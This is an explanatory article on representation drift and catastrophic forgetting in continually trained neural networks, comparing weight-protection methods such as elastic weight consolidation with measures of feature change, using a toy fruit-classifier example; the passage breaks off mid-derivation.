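# Representation drift in continually trained networks: why protecting important weights does not by itself preserve learned features

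## Weights, activations and features in a network that keeps learning

Representation drift is a lasting change in the internal activity that a fixed input produces in a neural network as the network continues to train. It matters most in continual learning, where a network learns from data that changes over time, usually one task after another, instead of from one large dataset all at once. Networks trained this way tend to lose earlier skills quickly. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the loss would be mild, because the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel in their effect on old ones. But experiments in 1989 and 1990 showed that even a little training on new data erased much of what a network had learned from old data, as *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts.

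One way to preserve what a network learned on an old task is to identify the weights that mattered for it and hold them nearly still. The features built from those weights may still change.

### One input, followed through two layers

Suppose a tiny network sorts grapefruit from bananas using two numbers, how yellow a fruit is and how round. Its first layer has two units. Unit A adds yellowness and roundness, and unit B subtracts roundness from yellowness. The second layer computes a score, A minus twice B, and a positive score means grapefruit. A fruit with yellowness 2 and roundness 1 gives 3 at unit A and 1 at unit B, so its score is 1. A banana with yellowness 2 and roundness 0 gives 2 at both units, so its score is −2. Many networks also replace negative sums with zero after the first layer, but neither fruit produces a negative sum there.

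The weights are the multipliers, four in the first layer and two in the second, and they are the same for every fruit. The activations are the numbers that units output for a given input, and a layer's activations form a vector, here (3, 1). The second layer is a readout, which is anything that turns activations into an answer. A readout can be a later layer, a final classifier (a "head"), or a probe that a researcher fits afterwards.

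A feature is a pattern in the input that a layer encodes, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the layer's activation space. In the fruit network each unit of yellowness adds (1, 1) to the activation vector and each unit of roundness adds (1, −1). Both features have a direction, and neither has a unit to itself. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write the general case as

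$$a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction and strength with which the layer encodes feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how much of that feature the input $x$ contains. Real layers often hold more features than units by letting the directions overlap, so finding them takes a tool. A common one is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sparse sum of many directions, each ideally standing for one concept. The linear picture is a working assumption, and it has known exceptions: days of the week, for example, seem to need more than one dimension.

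Suppose the network then trains on other fruit, and every first-layer weight shifts by 0.1 while the second layer stays fixed. Unit A now computes 0.9 times yellowness plus 0.9 times roundness, and unit B computes 1.1 times yellowness minus 0.9 times roundness. The original grapefruit now produces (2.7, 1.3), and its score falls from 1 to 0.1. The score of a slightly flatter grapefruit, with roundness 0.9, falls from 0.7 to −0.17, so it is now classified as a banana. The yellowness direction has rotated by almost six degrees, and the roundness direction has shrunk by a tenth without rotating. Masip and colleagues treat rotation and scaling as the two basic changes that continued training can make to a feature.

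The exact bookkeeping for a layer inside a larger network is in Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*. Write $K$ for the activations entering a layer and $W$ for its weights, with $i$ an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) and $t$ a later one. The change in the layer's response to the same inputs is

$$K_i(W_t - W_i) + (K_t - K_i)W_t$$

Freezing the layer's own weights removes only the part that contains $W_t - W_i$. The rest comes from upstream layers, and in the fruit example it causes all the damage. Methods that protect weights normally cover the upstream layers as well, so this isn't yet an argument against them. But nobody can judge how far a feature has moved by looking only at the weights of the layer that carries it.

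### Forgetting, and the settings in which researchers test for it

Forgetting is a loss of performance on an earlier task after training on later ones. Stability is a network's ability to keep what it has learned, and plasticity is its ability to learn something new. Increasing one tends to reduce the other, and an average score does not show which one a network lacks. A network with 0% accuracy on its first task and 100% on its second has the same average as one with 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Researchers therefore also report a network's performance on each task just after training on it, and how much that performance later drops.

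How hard the problem is depends on what the network knows at test time. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish three settings, and illustrate them with a standard set of handwritten digits split into five pairs that the network learns in turn:

- In task-incremental learning the network knows which pair a digit comes from and only has to choose between the two.
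- In domain-incremental learning the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change. The network has to say whether a digit is even or odd, without knowing the pair.
- In class-incremental learning it has to pick out the right digit from all ten.

In the task-incremental setting, the task is known, so each pair of digits can have its own head. A shift in the activations does no harm as long as that head can still separate its two digits, such as 0 and 1. In the class-incremental setting, all ten digits compete, so the same shift could lead the network to classify a 0 as a 7, even if 0 and 1 remain well separated. Results from task-incremental experiments therefore may not carry over to the class-incremental setting.

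Work on continual training often uses three techniques. Replay mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into later training. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) keep a weight matrix frozen and train a small correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. Prompts on a frozen backbone keep all the weights of a pretrained network fixed and train only a few extra input vectors that steer the network.

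### Drift with and without forgetting

Neuroscientists use "drift" more narrowly than machine-learning researchers do. In animals, the neurons that respond to a familiar place or smell can change over days and weeks while behaviour stays the same. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that also fits artificial networks. It defines drift as a cumulative change in the representation of a task while performance on the task stays the same. Noise that averages out doesn't count, and if performance falls, the change is called forgetting. Machine-learning papers often apply the word to any lasting change in activations, whether or not performance changes. This broader usage is convenient for comparing methods, but readers can easily mistake drift for forgetting.

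In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on 20 tasks of five image classes each. After every task, they passed the same held-out images from task 1 through the network and recorded the activations.

- Without any protection, the activations changed and accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed. This is forgetting.
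- With replay of 300 stored images per class, the activations kept changing from task to task, but accuracy on task 1 stayed high. This is drift in the neuroscientists' sense.
- With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises squared weight changes in proportion to each weight's importance for earlier tasks, the activations hardly changed. The cost fell on the later tasks, which the network learned poorly.

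Si and Qin set the EWC penalty very high and did not match the methods for performance. They treat the EWC network as an example of near-freezing, and it provides little evidence of what a lower penalty would do. The replay result is more informative because it shows that a network can keep a skill while the activations behind it change.

The fruit network can do this too. Starting from the original weights, an update to 1.1 and 1.1 for unit A and to 1.05 and −0.95 for unit B changes the old grapefruit's activations from (3, 1) to (3.3, 1.15). The readout, A minus twice B, is still exactly 1 because the activations moved in a direction that doesn't affect it. The readout is also unchanged for every other fruit at least as yellow as it is round. The size of a change in activations is a poor guide to its effect on the output, since the activation vector moved by 11% of its original length in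 this harmless update and by 13% in the one that made the network get a grapefruit wrong.

In a fourth combination, performance falls but the activations stay the same, which can happen when training changes the readout itself. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) state in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that if two networks behave differently, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classifier accounts for the whole difference. But networks with quite different activations can give the same outputs.

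### How to measure drift, and what each measure ignores

Four inputs might have activations (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) in a two-unit layer. The readout classifies each input by the sign of the first number, so the first two inputs belong to one class and the last two to the other. If further training rotates the activations by a quarter turn, they become (−1, 2), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (1, −2). The four points still form the same rectangle, but the old readout now gets only two of the four right, which is chance.

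The most direct measure compares each input's vector before and after, over a fixed set of probe inputs. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the rotated rectangle it is 0 for every input, which looks like total change. Cosine similarity ignores length, and correlation, a close relative, also ignores any constant added to all the units. Wu's relative change keeps the length:

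$$\frac{\|k'-k\|^2}{\|k\|^2} = (\rho-1)^2 + 2\rho(1-c)$$

Here $k$ and $k'$ are the old and new vectors, $\rho$ is the ratio of the new length to the old, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them. For a quarter turn, $\rho = 1$ and $c = 0$, so the right-hand side is 2 and each vector has moved by 141% of its original length.

All these numbers depend on the choice of probe inputs. Wu measured drift in a 48-layer language model through seven tasks, using general mathematics and code inputs as well as inputs from the tasks it had learned. Forgetting tracked drift on the learned tasks' inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but not drift on the general inputs. A general-purpose probe set can therefore miss the drift that matters for forgetting.

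Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works differently. It asks how similar each pair of inputs looks to the network, before and after, and compares the two tables of similarities. In the linear version of Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, $X$ and $Y$ hold the old and new activations, one row per input, with each column shifted to have mean zero:

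$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the activations leaves CKA unchanged, so the rotated rectangle scores 1, which means no change, even though another measure showed complete change for the same four points.

Kornblith and colleagues chose this invariance deliberately because they were comparing separately trained networks, where the order of the units is arbitrary and no readout is shared. It is much less suitable for a single network with a fixed head. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) makes the general point that transformed activations can receive a perfect similarity score even when the task loss varies greatly among them. Wu reports CKA only as a secondary statistic for the same reason.

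The measures also diverge in trained networks. In Si and Qin's replay networks, CKA in the three deeper stages was about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks, while the image-by-image correlations had fallen substantially. Much of that drift seems to be a movement of the whole arrangement that leaves the relations among images largely intact. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite and other geospatial data under corrupted inputs, treats cosine similarity and CKA as complementary for the same reason.

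Another weakness of CKA is that it depends mostly on the few directions along which activations vary most. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components, the directions of variation, from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with those of least variance. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two networks trained from different random starting points. CKA detected the change only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the activations had dropped from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%.

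Procrustes distance did better in the same test, crossing its threshold at about 85% of the components and 70% accuracy. It measures the difference that remains after one set of activations is rotated or reflected to fit the other as closely as possible. It therefore ignores rotation and is zero for the rectangle. Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, allow any linear map in the fitting, which also discounts stretching and shearing. They then take the largest mismatch over the old task's inputs.

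A linear probe tests whether activations still contain the information needed for the old task, even if their geometry has changed. A researcher trains one linear classifier on the old activations and another on the new ones, using the old task's labels both times, and compares their accuracy. On the rotated rectangle, the new classifier learns to use the second number and scores 100%. This accuracy doesn't show whether the network's own readout can still use the information, and the gap between probe accuracy and task accuracy is often large. *The Stable Recovery Manifold* (2026) cites earlier work in which probe accuracy exceeded task accuracy when networks forgot. A probe also tests only for information that helps predict the labels it was trained on.

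The measures sometimes agree. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) reports that CKA and Procrustes distance both closely tracked the loss of accuracy in 15 language models under increasing random noise (rank correlations above 0.9). But random noise is unlikely to produce a clean rotation, so this test provides little evidence about cases where the measures disagree. The replay networks suggest that continued training can produce a nearly clean rotation, and in that case a single similarity score can mislead in either direction.

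Researchers hold three views on whether keeping the important weights fixed is enough to prevent forgetting. The first is that good weight protection is enough, because activations stay the same if the weights that produce them do. Masip and colleagues argue for the second, that a method has to preserve the features themselves, along with the computations that build and read them across layers. The third is that features can change as long as whatever reads them still works, and van der Veldt and colleagues' account of replay supports this view.

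## The case for protecting important weights

A large network can usually perform a task equally well with many different settings of its weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) based their case for weight protection on this fact in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. With so many good settings, one that works for a new task B probably lies close to the one the network found for an old task A. The network can then learn B without forgetting A, as long as training on B ends at that nearby setting.

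Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) pulls each weight toward its old value, like a spring, and pulls harder the more the weight matters to task A. In the EWC experiments, a uniform penalty slowed the forgetting of task A but also kept the network from learning task B properly, because it held unimportant weights as tightly as important ones. Related methods keep language models close to their pretrained weights or confine each weight to an interval.

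On this view, harmful drift results from poor weight protection, and preventing it is a practical problem of holding the right weights still enough while leaving the others free to change.

### From Bayes' rule to a penalty on weights

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights, and $D_A$ and $D_B$ for the data of the two tasks. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a setting of the weights in light of both:

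$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) + \text{const}$$

The first term on the right is the loss on task B with its sign reversed. The second contains all the information from task A. Storing the second term exactly would make it possible to train on data from B alone and still solve the same problem as training on both tasks together.

For a real network the exact term is far too complicated to store. EWC uses a Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the old solution $\theta^*$. The true distribution peaks there, so its slope is zero, and the first part of a Taylor expansion that matters is the quadratic one:

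$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \text{const} - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top} H\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

The Hessian $H$ holds the second derivatives, which measure how sharply the fit to task A worsens as the weights move in each direction. It is expensive to compute, and away from an exact optimum it can have negative curvature, which no Gaussian allows. EWC therefore substitutes the Fisher information matrix:

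$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\top}\right]_{\theta=\theta^*}$$

One estimates the Fisher by feeding the network an old input $x$, drawing a label $y$ from the network's own predicted probabilities, and computing how strongly each weight affects the log-probability of that label. The Fisher needs only first derivatives and never has negative curvature. Benzing (2020) notes in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* that it equals the Hessian of the loss if the network's predicted probabilities match the true ones.

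A network with a million weights has a Fisher matrix with a trillion entries. EWC keeps only the million on the diagonal, each of which is the average squared derivative for one weight. The loss for task B becomes

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. When a third task arrives, common versions of EWC add up the importances from the first two and centre the penalty on the latest weights.

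### What the penalty guarantees

The Fisher also measures how much a network's predictions change. Write $\delta$ for the change in the weights, and use the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to compare the predictions before and after. Averaged over old inputs, and to second order in $\delta$,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\,\delta$$

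EWC relies on the guarantee that if $\delta$ is small and $\delta^{\top}F\delta$ is close to zero, the network's outputs on old inputs hardly change on average. Newer methods, including *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026), rely on the same guarantee.

The fruit network can show how good the approximation is and what we lose by keeping only the diagonal. Suppose a logistic function turns the network's score into a probability, so the original grapefruit's score of 1 becomes a 73% probability of grapefruit. Increasing unit A's weight on yellowness by 1 raises this score by 2, and increasing its weight on roundness by 1 raises it by 1. The same increases to unit B's weights lower the score by 4 and 2. The diagonal Fisher entries are proportional to the squares of these changes, so unit B's weight on yellowness is 16 times as important as unit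 A's weight on roundness.

The full Fisher approximately predicts the effects of both updates in the earlier example. For the harmful update, which cut the score from 1 to 0.1, $\delta^{\top}F\delta$ is 0.159. This gives a predicted KL divergence of 0.080, compared with a true value of 0.089. For the harmless update, which left the score at exactly 1, $\delta^{\top}F\delta$ is zero.

The diagonal does worse, giving 0.049 for the harmful update, less than a third of the full value, and 0.020 for the harmless one. It does not account for whether changes to different weights add up or cancel out. With $n$ weights, the full value can be up to $n$ times the diagonal one. A strong enough diagonal penalty still protects the old outputs, because $\delta^{\top}F\delta$ must go to zero when every $F_{ii}\delta_i^2$ does. But it also prevents many harmless changes, some of which the network needs to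 learn anything new.

The diagonal version works well in simple settings. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a fully connected network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with its own fixed scrambling of the pixels. Earlier attempts had achieved reasonable results on two scramblings, but a network trained with EWC learned many more with only a modest rise in errors. The Fisher matrices also showed that when two tasks differed strongly, the early layers relied on different weights for each, while layers near the output still shared theirs.

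They then trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or better). Without EWC, the total never reached 1 because the agent forgot each game as it learned the next. With EWC, it learned to play several. This agent also had a short-term replay memory for each game and some game-specific parameters, so EWC was not solely responsible for the result, but the comparison agent had no protection for its shared weights and failed. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found much less forgetting with EWC on scrambled and rotated digits, though new learning suffered slightly.

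### Three scores of importance that turn out to be nearly one

Two other methods use the same quadratic penalty with a different importance score. Synaptic Intelligence (SI) scores a weight by how much it contributed to the fall in the loss during training. At each step it multiplies the weight's gradient by its movement, then divides the total by the squared distance the weight travelled:

$$\omega_i^{\mathrm{SI}} = \frac{\max\left\{0,\; -\sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,\Delta\theta_i(t)\right\}}{\left(\theta_i(T)-\theta_i(0)\right)^2 + \xi}$$

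Here $\xi$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) waits until training is over and measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. If $q(x)$ is the vector of output probabilities,

$$\omega_i^{\mathrm{MAS}} = \mathbb{E}_x \left|\frac{\partial \|q(x)\|^2}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

This score doesn't need labels. Neither formula looks much like the Fisher information, but Benzing showed that both approximate its square root.

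SI's link to the Fisher diagonal is an accident of how people compute SI. Networks train on small random batches, so each measured gradient is the true gradient $g$ plus noise $\sigma$. SI uses the same batch to move the weight and to measure the gradient, so it multiplies the noise by itself. Under plain gradient descent, the product averages $g^2 + \sigma^2$ instead of $g^2$. In Benzing's experiments, this bias was five to six times larger than the quantity SI was meant to measure. Adam, the usual optimiser, also divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, so SI's sum behaves like the square root of that average. The average is itself a rough estimate of the Fisher diagonal.

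Benzing tested this with two modified versions of SI. The version without the bias scored 72.5% on a sequence of six image-classification tasks, compared with 74.4% for ordinary SI. The version with only the bias scored 75.1%, even though it measured only noise according to SI's original rationale. The theory also predicts that SI should perform worse with large batches, which contain less noise. With batches of 2,048, SI fell to 70.0%, while a version that used the square root of the squared gradients directly stayed at 74.4%.

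When a network is confident, one label dominates the output, and the MAS score reduces to roughly the average size of the gradient. The Fisher is the average of the squared gradient. If the gradients are mostly noise with a bell-shaped distribution, their average size is proportional to the square root of their average square, so MAS should be roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher. The measured correlations between the two were around 0.9 on scrambled digits and close to 1 on the image tasks.

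The choice of score made little difference in these experiments. On the image tasks, MAS reached 73.7%, the square root of the Fisher 73.5%, and the Fisher 73.1%. This helps the case for weight protection, because three quite different intuitions about importance led to nearly the same quantity. It also means a flaw in the Fisher may affect all three.

### Evidence that weight protection steadies activations

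Accuracy alone can't show whether protecting weights keeps representations from drifting. In *Natural continual learning* (2021), Kao, Jensen and colleagues examined the activations directly. They trained a recurrent network, which processes input step by step and feeds its activity back into itself, on 15 tasks in sequence. Each task was to distinguish two digits drawn as noisy pen strokes. The network had only 30 recurrent units, so the tasks had to compete for limited capacity. At test time, the network received the task's identity along with the input.

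For two of the early tasks, 4 against 5 and 1 against 7, Kao and colleagues presented 50 examples of each digit at many points in training and compared the responses of all 30 units with those recorded just after the network had learned the task. The responses changed while the network was learning the task, then stayed highly stable as it learned the remaining tasks. In a network that used replay instead, the responses to the old digits kept drifting. They attribute this difference to the weight penalty, which discourages moving away from the particular weights the network had when it learned the task, whereas replay allows any change in the weights that leaves the outputs the same.

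van der Veldt and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that penalties on weight changes counteract drift. The stable recordings, however, come from natural continual learning (NCL), which does more than penalise weight changes, and from a related method called DOWM, which works by restricting the direction of updates. They don't come from plain EWC. Nearer to that case is Si and Qin's near-frozen network under a very strong EWC penalty, which learned its later tasks poorly.

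NCL starts from the same Laplace approximation as EWC, but keeps a richer version of the Fisher matrix, called a Kronecker-factored approximation, that retains many of the interactions between weights within a layer. It also changes how the network moves towards the solution. Each update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \gamma\left[\Lambda^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell_B(\theta) - (\theta - \theta^*)\right]$$

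where $\ell_B$ is the log-likelihood of the new task's data, $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\Lambda$ is the importance matrix accumulated over old tasks. Multiplying by $\Lambda^{-1}$ shrinks the part of each step that lies along important directions and enlarges the part along unimportant ones. This is a soft form of gradient projection, a family of methods that remove the harmful part of each update before applying it. The second term is the familiar pull back towards the old weights.

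With ordinary gradient descent, the network can move far along an important direction before the penalty has much effect. In a small example with an exact posterior, Kao and colleagues showed that such a network can temporarily forget the old task before reaching a solution that works for both. If the new task's loss has several minima, the network can also settle in one where the old task is permanently forgotten.

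Their comparison in ordinary feedforward networks separates the effect of the weight penalty from that of the optimiser. The figures are average accuracies (%) after the last task. "KFAC" uses a weight penalty with the same kind of Fisher approximation as NCL, but with a standard optimiser.

| Benchmark and setting | No protection | EWC | KFAC | NCL | All tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
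| Split MNIST, task-incremental | 81.6 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Split MNIST, domain-incremental | 59.5 | 63.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 98.7 |
| Split MNIST, class-incremental | 19.9 | 20.1 | 20.0 | 69.3 | 98.3 |
| Split CIFAR-100, task-incremental | 61.4 | 75.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| Split CIFAR-100, domain-incremental | 18.4 | 20.0 | 26.6 | 38.8 | 46.9 |
| Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 26.4 | 49.8 |

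EWC closes most of the gap between unprotected training and training on all tasks at once, but only if the network is told which task it faces. If it must choose among all the classes, EWC does no better than training without protection, even with the best $\lambda$ from a search over 18 powers of ten. KFAC also fails there, while NCL does far better with the same kind of importance matrix. A good part of the apparent failure of weight protection therefore seems to come from the optimiser not using the importance information properly.

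A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The Bayesian derivation fixes $\lambda$ at 1 when the Fisher is summed over the old data, but in practice researchers raise it by several orders of magnitude. On six tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments, KFAC failed catastrophically at $\lambda = 1$ but matched projection methods at values from 100 to 1,000. Kao and colleagues suspected that a large penalty works partly by changing how Adam scales its steps, making them smaller along important directions. Raising $\lambda$ only in the part of Adam that sets this scaling, while leaving it at 1 in the gradient, was enough to prevent the catastrophic forgetting.

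### The defence that importance estimates were bad

A defender of weight protection can also blame its failures on the importance scores. The original EWC paper doesn't specify how to compute the Fisher information, and implementations vary. Van de Ven (2025) compared the common options in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*. The exact method follows the definition by averaging over every label the network might predict for each old example. Another method takes less computation because it samples a single label from the network's predictions. The "empirical Fisher" uses only the example's true label. The version that takes the least computation, found in the popular libraries Avalanche and PyCIL, sums the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, so gradients with opposite signs cancel.

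On five two-class image tasks from CIFAR-10, with known task identity and the best $\lambda$ for each method, the final accuracies were:

- 84.9% with the exact Fisher, and 84.6% when computed on only 500 examples
- 83.8% with sampled labels
- 83.3% with the empirical Fisher, and 83.4% with the batched version
- 69.5% with no EWC at all

Results with the exact and the empirical Fisher differ by 1.6 points, a little over twice the standard error of either figure. That difference is small compared with the roughly 14 points that any version of EWC gains. A badly tuned $\lambda$ is a larger risk. On the easier digit benchmark, all versions reached about 99%, but the batched version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. A researcher who copies $\lambda$ from a paper with a different implementation could end up with almost no protection or a nearly frozen network.

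Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, identified a more basic problem with the empirical Fisher, which gives little weight to examples the network has learned well. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and turns the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of that class, and the Fisher squares this gradient. An example that the network classifies correctly with probability 0.99 therefore contributes a factor of $0.01^2 = 0.0001$, which is 1,600 times smaller than the $0.4^2 = 0.16$ contributed by an example at 0.6.

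A weight's importance is normally computed at the end of training, when the network is confident about most of its examples. The penalty then depends mainly on the few examples the network hasn't learned well, so the weights it uses for what it has learned best get little protection.

The exact Fisher has a milder form of the same problem. Averaging over the network's own predicted labels gives $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0099 when $p = 0.99$ and 0.24 when $p = 0.6$, a ratio of only about 24. This may be part of why the exact version did somewhat better in van de Ven's comparison.

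To fix this, Liu and Chang reverse the sign of every logit, but only while computing importance. This turns a confidently correct prediction into a confidently wrong one, which has a large gradient. They also criticise a version of MAS that uses logits instead of probabilities. It assigns high importance to the weights of a class with a very negative logit, which wastes capacity because that class has almost no chance of being predicted.

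Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, traces the problem to the scale of the gradient, and not only in classification. The empirical Fisher weights every old example by the squared size of its loss gradient at the output. Improved EWC divides by that size, leaving only the direction in which the example is sensitive. A small constant in the denominator keeps the division stable, and examples with almost no gradient still contribute little.

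With two classes, the effect of each choice on the correct class's logit is easy to compute:

| Importance estimate | Factor at $p = 0.99$ | Factor at $p = 0.6$ | The confident example counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Fisher | 0.0001 | 0.16 | 1,600 times less |
| Exact Fisher | 0.0099 | 0.24 | 24 times less |
| Reversed logits | 0.98 | 0.36 | 2.7 times more |
| Normalised gradients, without the constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | the same |

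The empirical Fisher looks even worse as a measure of importance when some labels are wrong. Wiest trained small classifiers on data in which 5% of the labels were wrong. Under the empirical Fisher, the mislabelled examples supplied 78% of the total importance, so plain EWC was mostly protecting the network's response to errors in the data. Normalisation reduced their share to about 5%.

### How much the repairs gain

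Liu and Chang report large improvements with reversed logits. They trained ResNet-18 on 50 ImageNet classes and then on five more groups of ten, without storing old examples or telling the network which group an image came from. Final accuracy over all 100 classes was 11.4% with EWC, 21.1% with MAS and 66.2% with reversed logits. When the classes were split into 20 groups of five, the accuracies were 5.3%, 11.5% and 17.2%.

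A network that knew only the last group, but knew it perfectly, would score 10% in the first case and 5% in the second. The EWC baseline had therefore kept almost nothing from earlier groups. Vanishing importance could explain this, but so could a $\lambda$ too small for the estimate, especially as the experiments use PyCIL, one of the libraries whose EWC squares batched gradients. But when Kao and colleagues searched widely for $\lambda$ in this setting, EWC still performed about the same as no protection, so poor tuning is less likely to be the whole explanation.

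These results also limit how far Benzing's unification extends. MAS and EWC performed alike on scrambled digits and task-incremental images, but MAS was often about twice as accurate as EWC in Liu and Chang's class-incremental tests. Those tests used logits for MAS and true labels for EWC, whereas Benzing's analysis used probabilities for MAS and predicted labels for EWC.

Reversing the logits also helped a pretrained vision-and-language model that learned four tasks in turn. After the last task, the model trained with plain EWC had lost 91% of what it gained on the second task, a test of statements about pairs of photographs. With reversed logits, it had lost 27%. Accuracy on each new task was almost the same with both methods.

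The most careful comparison found a smaller gain. Wiest used validation data to choose $\lambda$ for each method, then evaluated each method once on held-out images from ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of everyday objects. Over ten orders of the classes, final accuracy was 2.0 percentage points higher with normalisation than with EWC (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). On TRACE, a sequence of language tasks, the two methods performed about equally well.

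A broader set of experiments compared the best configuration found for each method. On ImageNet-R, reversed logits did worse than plain EWC (56.9% against 59.8%), and the normalised version did better than both (63.3%). On image segmentation, plain EWC barely improved on no protection, but the normalised version raised the standard overlap score from 9 to 47 out of 100.

Repairs to EWC seem to help most where plain EWC had protected almost nothing, and only a little where it already worked, as on ImageNet-R, where it had doubled the accuracy of an unprotected network. The size of the gains may also differ between set-ups. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) compared five continual-learning methods, including SI and a running version of EWC, while varying how many layers of a ResNet-18 could train. The ranking of the methods changed with the number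 of trainable layers. Average agreement between rankings, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 across datasets. They kept $\lambda$ fixed throughout, so some of the changes in ranking may be due to tuning.

### A guarantee about outputs, close to the old solution

Better importance scores can't extend the guarantee beyond small changes in the weights. Suppose a two-class network classifies an old input with probability 0.99, and a weight change lowers the logit by 5. The probability falls to 0.40 and the answer flips. The exact Fisher predicts a KL divergence of 0.12 for this change, but the true value is 0.86. The Fisher approximation is accurate for small changes, which hardly affect a confident prediction, but it misses the steep drop that larger changes cause. The two repairs from 2026 can be understood as corrections for this error. They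 give weight to confident examples because later training may move the network well beyond the region where the approximation holds. The resulting importance scores no longer measure the curvature of the old loss, which was the Bayesian justification for the penalty.

Wiest points out that the importance scores also become outdated, because they stay fixed while the weights change, and that a single average over old inputs can hide a weight that matters a great deal to only a few of them. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) goes further and argues that the problem is penalising individual weights at all, however well they are scored. It argues that EWC can slow the overall change in old outputs without protecting the output directions most prone to forgetting.

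The guarantee also covers only the network's outputs, not its features. The harmless update to the fruit network changed the grapefruit's activations, yet the full Fisher assigns it a penalty of exactly zero. The diagonal version penalises it only because it does not account for the changes cancelling. A more accurate Fisher would therefore allow the hidden layer to change more in this case. The network's own readout still gives the same score, but the Fisher does not guarantee that a different readout of the hidden layer would be unaffected.

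## The case that protected weights still let features move

As in Wu's formula, part of the change in a layer's activations comes from its own weights and the rest from earlier layers. Krukowski, Helm and colleagues (2025), in *InTAct*, divide the change slightly differently. Write $W$ and $W'$ for the layer's old and new weights, with $\Delta W = W' - W$. Write $z$ and $z'$ for the inputs that reach the layer when the old and the new network process the same example. Then

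$$W'z' - Wz = \Delta W\,z' + W(z'-z)$$

The first term on the right is local drift, and the second is inherited drift. Wu's formula for the same total multiplies the weight change by the old input, and the input change by the new weights. The two versions differ only in which term includes the small product $\Delta W(z'-z)$.

In the fruit network, the harmful update moved the grapefruit's hidden activations from (3, 1) to (2.7, 1.3). Suppose the readout's weight on unit A also rises from 1 to 1.1. The local term is then 0.1 × 2.7 = 0.27 and the inherited term is −0.9, so the score falls from 1 to 0.37.

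If no weight changes and the network's inputs stay the same, both terms are zero. Strong enough weight protection therefore stops drift, and Si and Qin's EWC network, with $\lambda$ at 500,000, came close to that limit. Critics of relying on weight protection focus on weaker penalties, which leave the network able to learn. They argue that such a penalty can be small even when features change a great deal, and that it can also block harmless changes.

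### Weights that move together

Suppose a unit multiplies 100 inputs by 100 weights and adds up the results, and on some old example every input equals 1. Later training moves each weight by 0.01. If all the weights go up, the unit's activation on that example rises by 100 × 0.01 = 1. If half go up and half go down, the changes cancel and the activation stays the same.

Each weight has the same effect on the activation, so each has the same importance, $F$. Leaving out the factor $\lambda/2$, the diagonal penalty is

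$$\sum_{i=1}^{100} F\,(\pm 0.01)^2 = 0.01F$$

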